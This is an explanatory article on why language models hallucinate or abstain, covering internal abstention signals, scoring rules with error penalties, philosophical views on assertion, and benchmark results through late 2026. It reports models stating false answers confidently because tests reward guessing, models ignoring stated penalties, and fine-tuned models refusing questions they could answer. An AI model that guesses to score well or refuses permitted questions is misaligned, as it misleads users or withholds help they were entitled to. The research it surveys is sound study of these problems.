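Nguyen and colleagues looked for the cause of wrong decisions across more models. A transformer processes text in layers, and each component of a layer adds something to a running total, so they could calculate how far each component pushed the margin towards answering or abstaining. They then attached an adjustable dial to each component and trained the dials to separate answerable from unanswerable questions, with added pressure to open every dial in one run and to close every dial in another. Most dials moved with the pressure. The components whose dials did not, a median of 5.2% of the total, made up what they call the commit-abstain circuit.

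In these models, components in earlier layers made answering more likely, and components in later layers counteracted this, often too weakly to change the result. Anthropic found something like the reverse in Claude, where abstaining is the default and familiarity overrides it. The two studies used different models and methods, so language models may not all share a single mechanism.

Amplifying the late components, even 1,000 times, left the number of wrong decisions to answer largely unchanged. Nguyen and colleagues had more success with a small separate program that uses the circuit's activity to decide whether the model should answer. It was right 12.2 percentage points more often than decisions based on the model's own margin, and it produced 2.5 times fewer unnecessary abstentions. Some useful information inside the model is therefore lost before the output. The program had to learn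 from questions that people had already labelled as answerable or not, so it relied on those labels being correct.

### How many right answers caution costs

Yona and colleagues simulated what a system would lose by relying on signals of this quality. They created 25,000 artificial answers, a quarter of them wrong, and gave each a confidence score. Right answers tended to get higher scores, but the two ranges overlapped heavily. They then calibrated the scores almost perfectly, so any remaining difficulty had to come from poor discrimination. The AUROC was 0.71.

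Raising the threshold until wrong answers fell from 25% to 5% also discarded 52% of the right answers. With an AUROC of 0.85, the top of the range in published results, it would still discard about 28% of them. Keeping that loss below 5% would require an AUROC of at least 0.95, which Yona and colleagues say is far above that of any reported method for questions that depend heavily on factual knowledge.

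The 5% is a share of all questions, including those the system declines to answer. Out of 100 questions, the system would answer 36 correctly and 5 incorrectly, and decline 59, so about 12% of the answers it gave would be wrong. With the score distributions in the paper's appendix, reducing the error rate among given answers to 5% would mean withholding roughly 97% of the right answers. Reducing it to zero would mean declining every question, because wrong answers in those distributions can score arbitrarily close to the maximum.

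A real model's scores may be distributed differently, and the model with two levels of confidence in the earlier example loses less than the simulation would suggest. The simulation shows that a well-calibrated model can lose a great deal by being cautious, but it can't show that every model must.

Yona and colleagues suspect that the limit is fundamental, because models may not contain the information needed to separate all their errors from their knowledge. They point out that probes, small programs trained to detect true statements from a model's internal activity, often fail on new kinds of questions. They also cite an experiment in which models trained to confess learned to admit deliberate violations of safety rules. The training did not carry over to hallucinations, possibly because the models had no internal sign that anything was wrong.

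The opposing view is that models do represent truth, but researchers have not yet found good ways to extract it. The program that reads the commit-abstain circuit gives this view some support, since it recovered information that the model did not use in its output. However, no probe can detect an error learned from a consistent but mistaken source if the model's internal activity looks the same for that error as it does for a truth.

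### Expressing uncertainty

A model that is unsure of an answer can give it and mark it as doubtful, rather than state it flatly or withhold it. Yona and colleagues propose defining hallucination as a confident error, so that a wrong answer with a suitable warning no longer counts. Suppose a well-calibrated model is 60% confident in each of 100 answers. A strict rule against errors would make it withhold all 100, including about 60 right ones. Under their proposal, it gives all 100 and indicates how unsure it is.

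They call the aim faithful uncertainty, meaning that the model's wording matches its internal confidence. They argue that this is achievable in principle because it depends only on the model's own state. For example, a model can detect that its repeated guesses at a person's birthday disagree without knowing the true date.

For the same reason, faithful uncertainty doesn't make a model infallible. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time would faithfully express high confidence in it. Yona and colleagues call such cases "honest mistakes" and say that only more knowledge can remove them. The proposal therefore reduces hallucination but doesn't eliminate it, because their definition, too, counts a falsehood stated without qualification as a hallucination.

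A model could avoid confident errors by hedging every sentence, but its hedges would then be as uninformative as the constant 75%. Vague hedges are also hard to check. Liu and colleagues would not treat "X is likely true" as the same claim as "X is true", and they exclude the hedged claim from their definition of hallucination unless the model gives something testable, such as "X is 70% likely".

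Training a model to withhold answers is difficult because the right wording depends on what the model has learned. A fixed set of examples may teach it to say "I don't know" about a fact it knows, or to sound sure about one it doesn't. *Stick to What You Know*, a 2026 study of fine-tuning, tried to avoid this by matching the training answers to the model's own knowledge. It then tested the trained models on questions with false premises, invented concepts, or made-up nouns in place of real ones. The version that abstained most often on ordinary factual questions also declined far more of the unanswerable ones, but it sometimes refused questions it should have answered.

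### Whether a transformer can represent ignorance

Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI argue that models guess partly because tests reward guessing over abstaining. Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reply that changing the rewards can't solve the problem, because a transformer has nothing inside it that corresponds to not knowing.

1. A transformer always computes a next token, so it has no means of withholding output.
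2. Its probabilities reflect patterns in text. A low probability indicates that a wording is rare, not that the model lacks a fact.
3. It therefore can't detect where its knowledge ends. It can learn to write "I don't know" only as another pattern of words, which it will reproduce in contexts that resemble its training examples.
4. When no such pattern applies, it fills the gap with plausible text.

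The first step is true, but it doesn't prevent a model from abstaining, because "I don't know" is also a sequence of tokens.

The evidence on internal signals counts against the third step, because it shows that models can at least sometimes detect missing information. In Claude, unfamiliar names leave the "can't answer" features active, and researchers can make the model answer or abstain by changing related features. Nguyen and colleagues tested 30 combinations of model and question set, and in all of them the margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions better than chance.

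A model doesn't need a belief to withhold an answer. Ackermann and Emanuilov could argue, perhaps rightly, that such signals are still statistical patterns and don't amount to knowledge or belief. But the model's internal signals can be useful if they usually accompany errors, just as a smoke alarm with no concept of fire is useful because smoke usually accompanies fire.

The weaker claim, that these signals are unreliable, is much better supported. Familiarity with a name can lead a model to answer when it doesn't know the answer, and the models still leaned towards answering more than a quarter of the unanswerable questions. Nothing in the evidence suggests that a present-day language model can use its internal signals to guarantee that it is never wrong.

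They also fine-tuned a model to abstain, and only 56.7% of its abstentions were appropriate. This shows that one training method worked badly on one model, but it doesn't test OpenAI's proposal to change how the main tests score wrong answers and abstentions.

### The Licensing Oracle

Ackermann and Emanuilov instead propose taking the decision away from the model. Their Licensing Oracle, introduced in *Stemming Hallucination in Language Models Using a Licensing Oracle* (2025), is an outside program that checks each factual claim before the user sees it. It holds a knowledge graph, a database that stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Colorado River, flows through, Utah).

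The system works in four steps:

1. The language model drafts a reply, and another program extracts its factual claims in this three-part form.
2. The oracle checks each claim against the knowledge graph and a set of logical rules.
3. If the claim passes, the system shows it to the user. Otherwise the system abstains.
4. The system records which facts and rules led to the decision.

One rule requires that rivers flow through states and not the other way round. Another requires a river's source to be higher than its mouth. Such rules catch absurd claims, but "The Colorado River flows through Ohio" breaks neither of them, so the oracle must also check that the graph supports the claim. A rule can also be too strict. Ackermann and Emanuilov suggest checking claims of philosophical influence by whether the two lifespans overlap, which would block the true claim that Aristotle influenced Thomas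 Aquinas. That mistake reduces coverage but doesn't let a false claim through.

The system answered questions about American rivers and philosophers with 89.1% accuracy, and every answer the oracle let through was reportedly correct. Ordinary retrieval, with no check on the answer, raised accuracy from 50.1% to 89.5% but still produced false answers. The check therefore removed the false answers while lowering accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points.

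The perfect score assumes that the system extracts every claim correctly, as a footnote states. Suppose a reply states that the Colorado River does not flow through Utah, and the extracting program misses the word "not". The oracle would then check the opposite claim, find it in the graph and let the false sentence through. If the extraction is perfect and the graph is correct, the absence of false answers follows almost directly from the design.

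These results don't settle whether hallucination comes from the transformer's architecture or from incentives, though Ackermann and Emanuilov take them as proof that it comes from the architecture. A filter that blocks false claims works whatever produced them, so the oracle would have blocked the same errors if bad incentives had caused them all.

It does counter the argument that a model needs perfect self-knowledge to abstain. The oracle doesn't use the model's confidence, and the system can avoid giving false answers even if the model is wrong about every river. Like the proof checker, the oracle only has to be right about the claims it approves.

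### What a limited source can guarantee

A knowledge graph doesn't have to be complete for the system to be sound. If Utah is missing from the Colorado River's entry, the system can abstain when asked whether the river flows through Utah. But if it treats missing facts as false, it will wrongly answer "No", or wrongly claim that the river flows only through the listed states. Both kinds of answer are safe only if the entry is complete as well as correct.

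An error in the source is more serious. Like Karpowicz's checker, the oracle guarantees only that an answer matches the source, so it would accept an answer that repeats a misprint and reject the correct one.

Ordinary retrieval gives a weaker guarantee than this, because nothing forces the model to follow the documents. The search may return the wrong page, or the model may misread the right one or add details from its training. Ackermann and Emanuilov cite a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues that found commercial legal research tools built on retrieval hallucinated in 17% to 33% of cases, although vendors had claimed that such tools did not hallucinate.

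Retrieval can even introduce an error that the model would not have made without it. Suppose a model has learned "Canberra" from thousands of texts, and a search returns the misprinted almanac. In an example from Liu and colleagues, the conflict policy lets retrieved documents override the model's memory. Under that rule the model should answer "Sydney", which is false. The opposite rule would keep "Canberra", but would also keep outdated facts that a search could have corrected. Yona and colleagues argue that a model with a search engine therefore still needs a good measure of its own uncertainty, both to decide when to search and to weigh what it finds.

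A more cautious rule is to answer only when several sources agree. The sources can contain errors, because an answer that two of them share is wrong only if both made the same mistake. If each is wrong on 1% of questions and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on only one question in 10,000, and even then their answers will often differ. But if the second almanac copied its list from the first, it will repeat the misprint, and their agreement will add no evidence.

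## When answering is worth the risk of error

Checking a confidence score or a second source can lower the chance of a wrong answer, but rarely to zero. A system that answers questions about the world therefore needs a rule for how much risk to accept, and that rule depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

Someone who is given a wrong date has no reason to look elsewhere, as they might after hearing "I don't know". OpenAI's published guidelines for its models rank a right answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. As Kalai and colleagues point out in their *Nature* article, this ranking doesn't specify how much better each outcome is than the next, and that varies with the question. A wrong expansion of an acronym usually does little harm, while a wrong weight limit for a lift could kill someone.

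### The threshold rule

Suppose a right answer earns one point, an abstention earns none and a wrong answer loses L points, where L is the error penalty. If the chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is p − (1 − p)L. This is above zero, the score for abstaining, when:

p > L/(1 + L)

The table gives this threshold for four penalties, with the expected score of an answer that is 80% likely to be right.

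| Error penalty L | Answer if the chance of being right is above | Expected score at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.8 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.6 |
| 3 | 75% | 0.2 |
| 9 | 90% | −1.0 |

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, credits the rule to C. K. Chow, who in 1970 analysed when a pattern-recognition machine should reject an item instead of classifying it.

An examiner can get the same decisions by rewarding abstention instead of penalizing wrong answers. With L = 3, the scores for a right answer, an abstention and a wrong answer are 1, 0 and −3. Adding 3 to each and dividing by 4 turns them into 1, 0.75 and 0, and the threshold is still 75%. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses another version, in which a right answer earns 0.15 and a wrong one loses 0.85 when the threshold is 85%. It adds that such a rule creates an incentive but doesn't ensure that the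 model's estimate of its chance of being right is accurate.

The earlier model with two levels of confidence illustrates the rule. It gets 75 questions right and 25 wrong if it answers everything, but 57 right and 3 wrong if it gives only its 60 confident answers. With no penalty for errors, answering everything scores higher, 75 points to 57. With a penalty of L = 1 point per error, giving only the confident answers scores higher, 54 to 50, and with L = 3 the gap grows to 48 to 0.

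### An unlimited penalty

With a penalty of 19 points, even the 60 confident answers score zero in total, since the 57 right ones earn 57 points and the 3 wrong ones lose 57. Above 19, this model does best by abstaining on every question. To break even, an answer needs a 99% chance of being right if the penalty is 99 points, and a 99.9% chance if it is 999. The threshold approaches 100% as the penalty grows without limit.

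The instruction "never be wrong" amounts to an unlimited penalty for errors, because no number of right answers can make up for a wrong one. A system that follows it may answer only when it is certain. If the system allows even a one-in-a-billion chance of a misprint, or of a change in the law this morning, it must abstain when asked whether Canberra is the capital of Australia, though most people would say they are certain of it. A system that is never completely certain of any fact about the world must therefore abstain on all of them.

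The ten-capitals program can still exist. If its ten entries are correct, it never gives a false answer, however likely anyone thinks a misprint is. But if the penalty for a false answer were unlimited, its programmer would have to be certain of all ten facts before releasing it. That requires far less than omniscience, but strictly speaking, no one has even that much certainty.

People who ask for a system that is never wrong probably have in mind a large but finite penalty for errors. For example, someone who would accept a one-in-a-billion risk of a wrong answer to learn the capital of Australia considers a wrong answer less than a billion times as bad as a right answer is good.

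### How small risks add up

Even when the penalty for errors is low enough that each answer is worth giving on its own, at least one error can be very likely over many answers. Suppose a long reply makes 100 independent claims, each with a 99% chance of being true. The chance that all of them are true is 0.99^100, or 36.6%, so the chance of at least one error is 63.4%.

| Chance that each claim is true | At least one error in 10 claims | In 100 claims | In 1,000 claims |
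|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 9.6% | 63.4% | 99.996% |
| 99.9% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 99.99% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

These figures assume that errors are independent. If all 100 claims come from one document that is either entirely right or entirely wrong, the chance of an error stays at 1%. At the other extreme, suppose a lottery has 100 tickets and one winner. "This ticket will lose" is 99% likely to be true of each ticket, but anyone who says it of all 100 is certain to be wrong once.

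The length of a reply therefore matters if the judge marks it as a whole, as under Liu and colleagues' definition, where one false claim makes the whole output a hallucination. Suppose an entirely correct reply earns one point whatever its length, a reply with any false claim loses L points, and each claim independently has a 99% chance of being true. The reply is then worth giving if it makes at most 68 claims when L = 1, 28 when L = 3, or 10 when L = 9.

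The philosopher David Makinson described a related puzzle in 1965, now called the preface paradox. An author has checked every statement in a book and believes each one. But the author also knows that books like this one nearly always contain mistakes, and so writes in the preface that this one does too. Each belief seems reasonable, but they can't all be true, because if the book has no mistakes, the preface is false.

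One response is to count a belief as reasonable if it is highly probable. It can then be reasonable to believe each of 100 statements, because each is 99% likely, but not to believe that all of them are true, which may be only 37% likely. This means giving up a principle that many philosophers want to keep, that someone who reasonably believes two things may also believe both together.

Admitting to likely mistakes is honest, but it can guarantee an error. Suppose the book makes 300 independent claims, each 99% likely to be true. The chance that at least one is false is 95.1%, so even with L = 9 the author may add "At least one of these 300 claims is false." Adding it eliminates the 4.9% chance that the book contains no false statements, because either at least one of the 300 claims is false or the added sentence is.

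### What a speaker owes to truth

Philosophers have long debated how to weigh the value of truth against the danger of error. Suppose a visitor asks a museum guide when a painting was made. The guide remembers from a catalogue that it dates from 1642, and is 95% sure.

In his 1876 address "The Ethics of Belief", the mathematician W. K. Clifford wrote that "it is wrong always, everywhere, and for anyone, to believe anything upon insufficient evidence." Oliveira, in *Clifford, William Kingdon*, calls this one of the most memorable sentences in the history of philosophy. Clifford's main example is a shipowner who talks himself out of his doubts about an old ship and sends it to sea full of emigrants, who drown. Clifford thought the owner would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely, because the evidence he had gave him no right to believe it was safe.

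Clifford's standard requires sufficient evidence, so the guide doesn't have to know everything, or even be right. If the catalogue is good evidence and he has no reason to doubt his memory, he may believe the date and state it. If the date turns out to be a misprint, he has said something false but done nothing wrong. He would have done wrong by picking 1642 at random, even if that date was correct. The standard would forbid all error only if nothing short of proof counted as sufficient evidence.

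William James replied to Clifford in "The Will to Believe" (1896) that knowing the truth and avoiding error are separate aims, and that a person has to decide how much weight to give each. Someone who cared only about avoiding error could succeed by believing nothing. James compared Clifford to a general who tells his soldiers to stay out of battle forever so that nobody gets wounded. In the scoring rule, L is the weight given to avoiding error relative to knowing the truth, and the general's policy corresponds to an infinite L.

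James defended belief without sufficient evidence only for choices that are live, momentous and forced, and that the evidence can't settle. A choice is forced if declining to choose has the same effect as choosing one of the options. The guide's choice isn't forced, because he can say he is unsure and check the catalogue. James would let him risk an error more readily than Clifford would, but James's argument doesn't justify inventing a date.

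In *Gambling with Truth* (1967), Isaac Levi gave a rule for weighing the risk of error against the value of information. His inquirer can choose an answer that is less specific than a full answer but more informative than "I don't know". In the simplest case, there are n equally informative candidates, and the inquirer sets a number q between 0 and 1, where a lower q means more caution. Keeping a candidate open raises the chance that the answer includes the truth by that candidate's probability, but the lost information counts against it by q/n. The inquirer therefore rules out every candidate with a probability below q/n and accepts that the truth is among the rest.

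Suppose the guide considers four dates: 1642 with a probability of 70%, 1640 with 15%, 1639 with 10% and 1650 with 5%. With q = 1, the cut-off is 25%, and he answers "1642". With q = 0.5, the cut-off is 12.5%, and he answers "1640 or 1642". With q = 0.1, the cut-off is 2.5%, so he rules nothing out and suspends judgement. Levi's method is about what an inquirer should accept, but a speaker can also use it to choose between "30 September" and "sometime in autumn".

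In *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), Timothy Williamson defends the rule that one should assert only what one knows. Since nobody can know a falsehood, a speaker who always follows the rule never asserts one. The speaker doesn't have to be omniscient, because the rule applies only to what they choose to assert. A guide who knows the date of one painting and stays silent about all the others follows the rule fully.

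Williamson holds that high probability isn't enough to make an assertion proper. A person with one ticket in a lottery of a million can't properly assert "My ticket lost" before hearing the result, because they don't know it. A lucky guess isn't enough either. But a speaker can know something without being in a position to know that they know it, and can reasonably believe they know something that is in fact false. The guide with the misprinted catalogue breaks the rule, although he has a good excuse. Williamson's rule therefore forbids every false assertion, but speakers have no sure way to tell whether they are following it.

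### How tests reward guessing

Most tests of language models set L at zero, so abstaining earns nothing and a guess might earn a point. As Kalai and colleagues note in OpenAI's post, a model that guesses someone's birthday with no information has a 1-in-365 chance of being right. Over thousands of questions, those chances make a model that guesses look better than one that abstains.

The *Nature* article proves that abstaining is never a model's best choice under right-or-wrong marking, whatever probabilities it assigns to the possible answers. The proof assumes that the list of possible answers is finite and that at least one would be marked right. At least one answer must then have a chance above zero of being marked right, and giving that answer has a higher expected score than abstaining. In the 2025 preprint, Kalai and colleagues imagine a model that never hallucinates and always indicates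 when it is unsure. An otherwise identical model that guesses when unsure would outscore it on most current tests.

Kalai and colleagues also checked ten influential tests that featured on four leaderboards. Only WildBench gave any credit for "I don't know", and it gave little. It uses another language model to mark real conversations out of ten. A reply that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4, while a fair reply containing hallucinations gets 5 or 6, so a model may still gain by inventing something.

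*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about four other common tests, including MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on many subjects, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. It notes that the incentive to guess is strongest in multiple-choice tests, where even a random guess has a fair chance of being right. When a model has to write its own answer, guessing helps only if the model has some relevant information.

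SimpleQA's design is an exception because it separates wrong answers from questions not attempted. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), which introduced the benchmark, says that an ideal model wouldn't attempt questions it isn't confident about. However, developers often report only the accuracy figure from SimpleQA.

### GPT-5-mini and o4-mini

In OpenAI's SimpleQA results, o4-mini answered slightly more questions correctly than GPT-5-thinking-mini, but a penalty for errors reverses their order. With L = 1, a model's score is its percentage of right answers minus its percentage of wrong ones, so GPT-5-thinking-mini scores 22 − 26 = −4 and o4-mini scores 24 − 75 = −51.

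For the *Nature* article, Kalai and colleagues reran the test, first with the plain questions and then with an instruction to always give a best guess. The last column shows the score per 100 questions with L = 1.

| Model and instruction | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score at L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, plain question | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |
| o4-mini, plain question | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |
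| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% | −54.9 |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% | −59.1 |

On the plain questions, a very small penalty reverses the ranking. The two models tie at L = 0.08, and GPT-5-mini leads at any higher penalty. But both score below zero at L = 1, so a program that always output "I don't know" would score higher.

GPT-5-mini was also more accurate when both models were given the same instruction to guess, so its lower accuracy on the plain questions came from abstaining more, not from having less knowledge. Guessing on about 62 more questions in every 100 gave it about 6 more right answers and about 56 more wrong ones. Fewer than 10% of these extra guesses were right, so most of its abstentions had been sensible under any penalty above about a tenth of a point per wrong answer.

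### The experiment in *Nature*

A developer who has a method for reducing hallucination may not adopt it if it lowers the model's score on the main tests. Kalai and colleagues tested whether different scoring would remove that obstacle. In February 2026 they put all 4,326 SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. (A copy of the experiment's code page, *Reproducing the experiments*, lists GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-5.)

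The method they tested was a simple consistency check:

1. The model answers the question twice, independently.
2. The same model judges whether the two answers agree.
3. If they agree, the system gives the first answer. Otherwise it abstains.

The experiment used two kinds of test. In a closed-rubric test, the prompt contains only the question, and the examiner applies the penalty afterwards. In an open-rubric test, the prompt also includes the scoring rule, for example that an abstention earns 75% of the credit for a right answer. The penalties were 0, 1, 3 and 9. The table gives average scores per question for penalties 0 and 1, with arrows pointing from the score before the consistency check to the score after it.

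| Model | Unstated, L = 0 | Unstated, L = 1 | Stated, L = 0 | Stated, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The first column is ordinary accuracy, and the check lowered it for all four models. Subtracting the second column from the first gives the share of wrong answers. The check cut that share from 28% to 9% for Gemini 3 Pro, from 44% to 14% for GPT-5, from 47% to 15% for Grok 4 and from 30% to 20% for Claude Opus 4.5. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected a method that removed about two thirds of the errors for three of the models.

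With L = 1, the check raised every score, whether or not the prompt stated the penalty. Even without the check, stating the penalty raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22.

In the third column, the prompt states that errors carry no penalty, which makes abstaining pointless. Kalai and colleagues therefore replaced the check with a step in which the model picks the better of its two answers. The small gains in that column come from choosing between guesses, so the comparison with the check is less direct. They show that a system told the scoring rule can switch between caution and guessing, so that caution no longer lowers its accuracy.

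At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by always abstaining. The prompt stated the stakes, and with one exception the models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough to bring their scores up to zero.

Kalai and colleagues call the experiment stylised and say it isn't a controlled comparison between the models, since they used default settings and didn't adjust for cost. They also acknowledge that closed tests have an advantage, because real users rarely state a confidence threshold. Even a model that follows stated penalties perfectly would have to estimate how serious an error would be when someone asks about a lift without stating a penalty.

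### Objections to the incentive explanation

The experiment shows which methods a scoring rule favours, but Kalai and colleagues trained no models, so it doesn't show that models trained under a different rule would hallucinate less. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that the 2025 preprint names both missing knowledge and the reward for guessing as causes of hallucination but doesn't separate them by experiment.

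Others doubt that developers would want the change. In *Fixing Hallucinations Would Destroy ChatGPT, Expert Finds*, Tangermann reports that Wei Xing, a lecturer at the University of Sheffield, thinks AI companies have no economic incentive to fix the problem. Kate Soule, who works on IBM's Granite models, agrees that tests now reward risky guesses, but IBM Think reports her warning that a model that always says "I don't know" isn't very useful either. Applied to the scoring rule, her point is a reason not to set L too high.

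Many models also appear to ignore penalties stated in the prompt. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave models penalties of up to 100 points for wrong answers. At 100 points, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure. On very hard questions, the models still answered almost everything. Telling them to use their own confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference.

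Wang, Zhou and colleagues then stopped letting the models decide whether to answer. They compared each model's stated confidence with the threshold and counted its answer only if the confidence was high enough. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, this raised the average score of all ten models at penalties of 10 or more. All ten still scored below zero, because they were often confident and wrong. Gemini 3 Flash, for instance, reported an average confidence of 89%. The researchers caution that a model's stated confidence may not match its internal confidence.

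Moon tested the open-rubric wording from the *Nature* article on smaller, openly available models. The main set was 12 versions of four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. With a stated threshold of 75%, these abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding a line that told them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. But with that line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the abstention rate by only 0.8 percentage points. The abstentions were mostly a response to the offered reply rather than the stakes, so a high abstention rate doesn't show that a model is weighing risk.

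These results don't contradict the *Nature* experiment, in which larger models abstained more at higher penalties. Moon says the findings don't cover frontier models, and Wang, Zhou and colleagues used different questions and mostly smaller or cheaper models. In all three studies, models that knew the penalty sometimes still scored worse than a program that never answers.

Moon also applied the threshold outside the model. A separate program asked the model whether its answer was correct, used questions with known answers to convert the response into a probability, and gave the answer only if that probability exceeded the threshold. The program did become more cautious as the threshold rose, answering 46% of questions at 50%, 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%. However, when Moon set up the conversion on one collection of trivia questions and used it on another that included more obscure subjects,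 the program answered 29% of questions at the 75% threshold and scored below a system that always abstains. The threshold was correct, but the probabilities were too high for the new questions.

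## How often current models answer wrongly or abstain

A model that knows more than another may still give more wrong answers, because errors also depend on how often a model abstains when it can't answer correctly. OpenAI's two models on SimpleQA differed in this way. A harder test covering many more models measures knowledge and error separately.

### The questions and grades in AA-Omniscience

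Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, introduced the test in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). The test's 6,000 questions covered 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. A program built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and reworded or discarded ambiguous ones. The company also tried each question on models from several developers to make sure the final set was hard.

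The model being tested has no search engine or other tools. Its instructions tell it to give only the answer, and that admitting it doesn't know is better than getting the answer wrong. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then gives each reply one of four grades. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place:

- "24.8" is correct.
- "25" is partially correct, because it is accurate but less precise than the question requires.
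- "28.0" is incorrect.
- "I'm not certain of the exact value" counts as not attempted.

The grader doesn't penalize a guess if the model also says it doesn't know. In one example from the grader's instructions, a model is asked who first proposed a certain thought experiment in philosophy. It replies that it doesn't know, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. The grader marks this reply as not attempted, even though Ginet is the right answer.

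### Two ways to count errors

Let c, p, i and a be the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and unattempted questions. The test's main measures are:

net score = 100 × (c − i)/(c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i/(p + i + a)

The net score applies an error penalty of L = 1 and ranges from −100 to 100. A model that abstained on every question would score zero and would have ranked fourth among the 36 models in the original paper.

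The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model failed to answer correctly, rather than among all questions. The table shows how the two measures differ for two invented models, each asked 100 questions.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 60 | 20 |
| Incorrect | 20 | 3.2 |
| Partially correct or not attempted | 20 | 76.8 |
| Hallucination rate | 20/40 = 50% | 3.2/80 = 4% |
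| Wrong answers as a share of all questions | 20% | 3.2% |
| Wrong answers as a share of correct and incorrect answers | 25% | 13.8% |
| Net score | 40 | 16.8 |

Model A has a hallucination rate of 50%, but only a quarter of its definite answers are false. Model B has a hallucination rate of only 4%, but about one in seven of its definite answers is false.

The definition of the hallucination rate is easy to misread. The news article *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* describes it as wrong answers divided by all answers, but also reports 54% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate for the same model. Those can't both be shares of the same questions, since they add up to 142%.

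The rate can even rise when a model learns something. Suppose a model gets 20 questions right and 40 wrong, and abstains on 40, so its rate is 40/80, or 50%. If it then learns the answers to the 40 questions on which it abstained, it gets 60 right and 40 wrong, and its rate rises to 100%, although it gives no more false answers than before. The rate therefore measures how often a model answers wrongly rather than abstaining when it lacks the right answer. To know how often a model will give a false answer overall, a user also needs its accuracy.

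### Results in November 2026

On 1 November 2026, a different model led each measure in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026). Two Google models had the lowest hallucination rates, Gemini 4 Argon at 4% and Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was the most accurate, with 68% of questions right. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

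Fable 5.1, the model with the widest knowledge on this test, answered 68% of questions correctly. Its net score of 46 is its percentage of right answers minus its percentage of wrong ones, so it answered about 22% wrongly. It therefore gave a false answer to 22 of every 32 questions it didn't get right, a hallucination rate of about 69%.

The table repeats the calculation for Carbon and for four models from the original paper. "Neither" covers partially correct answers and abstentions.

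| Model | Correct | Wrong | Neither | Hallucination rate | Share of definite answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **November 2025, original questions** | | | | | |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 33% | 49% | 46% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 22% | 64% | 50% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% | 56% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 62% | 26% | 58% |
| **November 2026, revised questions** | | | | | |
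| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 24% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 7% |

Argon's net score isn't among the three highest, so it is at most 46. Since its hallucination rate is 4%, Argon answered at most about 48% of the questions correctly and roughly 2% to 4% wrongly. It abstained or gave a partial answer on at least half.

Argon had a lower hallucination rate than Gemini 4 Carbon and answered a smaller share of all questions wrongly. Carbon came first on net score because it answered many more questions correctly. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) nevertheless describes Carbon as the frontier model least likely to hallucinate, based on its net score.

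Whether Carbon or Fable 5.1 scores higher depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. With no penalty, Fable 5.1 scores higher. With a penalty of half a point, which Jackson and colleagues suggest for a future version, the two are about level. With a penalty of 9 points (L = 9), Carbon would score about 18 points per 100 questions, still better than always abstaining, and Fable 5.1 would score −130.

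Developers' accounts of their newest models contain less detail. According to Tom's Hardware, Google says Carbon does more than Argon to cut unsupported claims from its replies. This is consistent with Carbon's higher hallucination rate, because a test of short answers from memory measures something different. *Gemini 4 Argon*, by the blogger thezvi, concludes from Google's reports that Argon hallucinates less, but notes that Google still lists hallucinations among the model's limitations.

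### What changed in a year

The best net score rose from 4.8 at the test's launch in November 2025 to 54 a year later, but the two scores come from different question sets. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the revised test has 3,000 questions, half the original number. The company removed questions that had become too easy to distinguish between models, so most models score lower on the new version.

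Results on the original questions avoid this problem. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* still used them, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with a net score of 44. The highest accuracy on those questions had risen as well:

- 39% in the original paper, for Grok 4 and GPT-5.
- 53% later in November 2025, for Gemini 3 Pro, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*.
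- 57% in spring 2026, for GPT-5.5, according to Artificial Analysis.
- 67% in September 2026, for Claude Fable 5.1.

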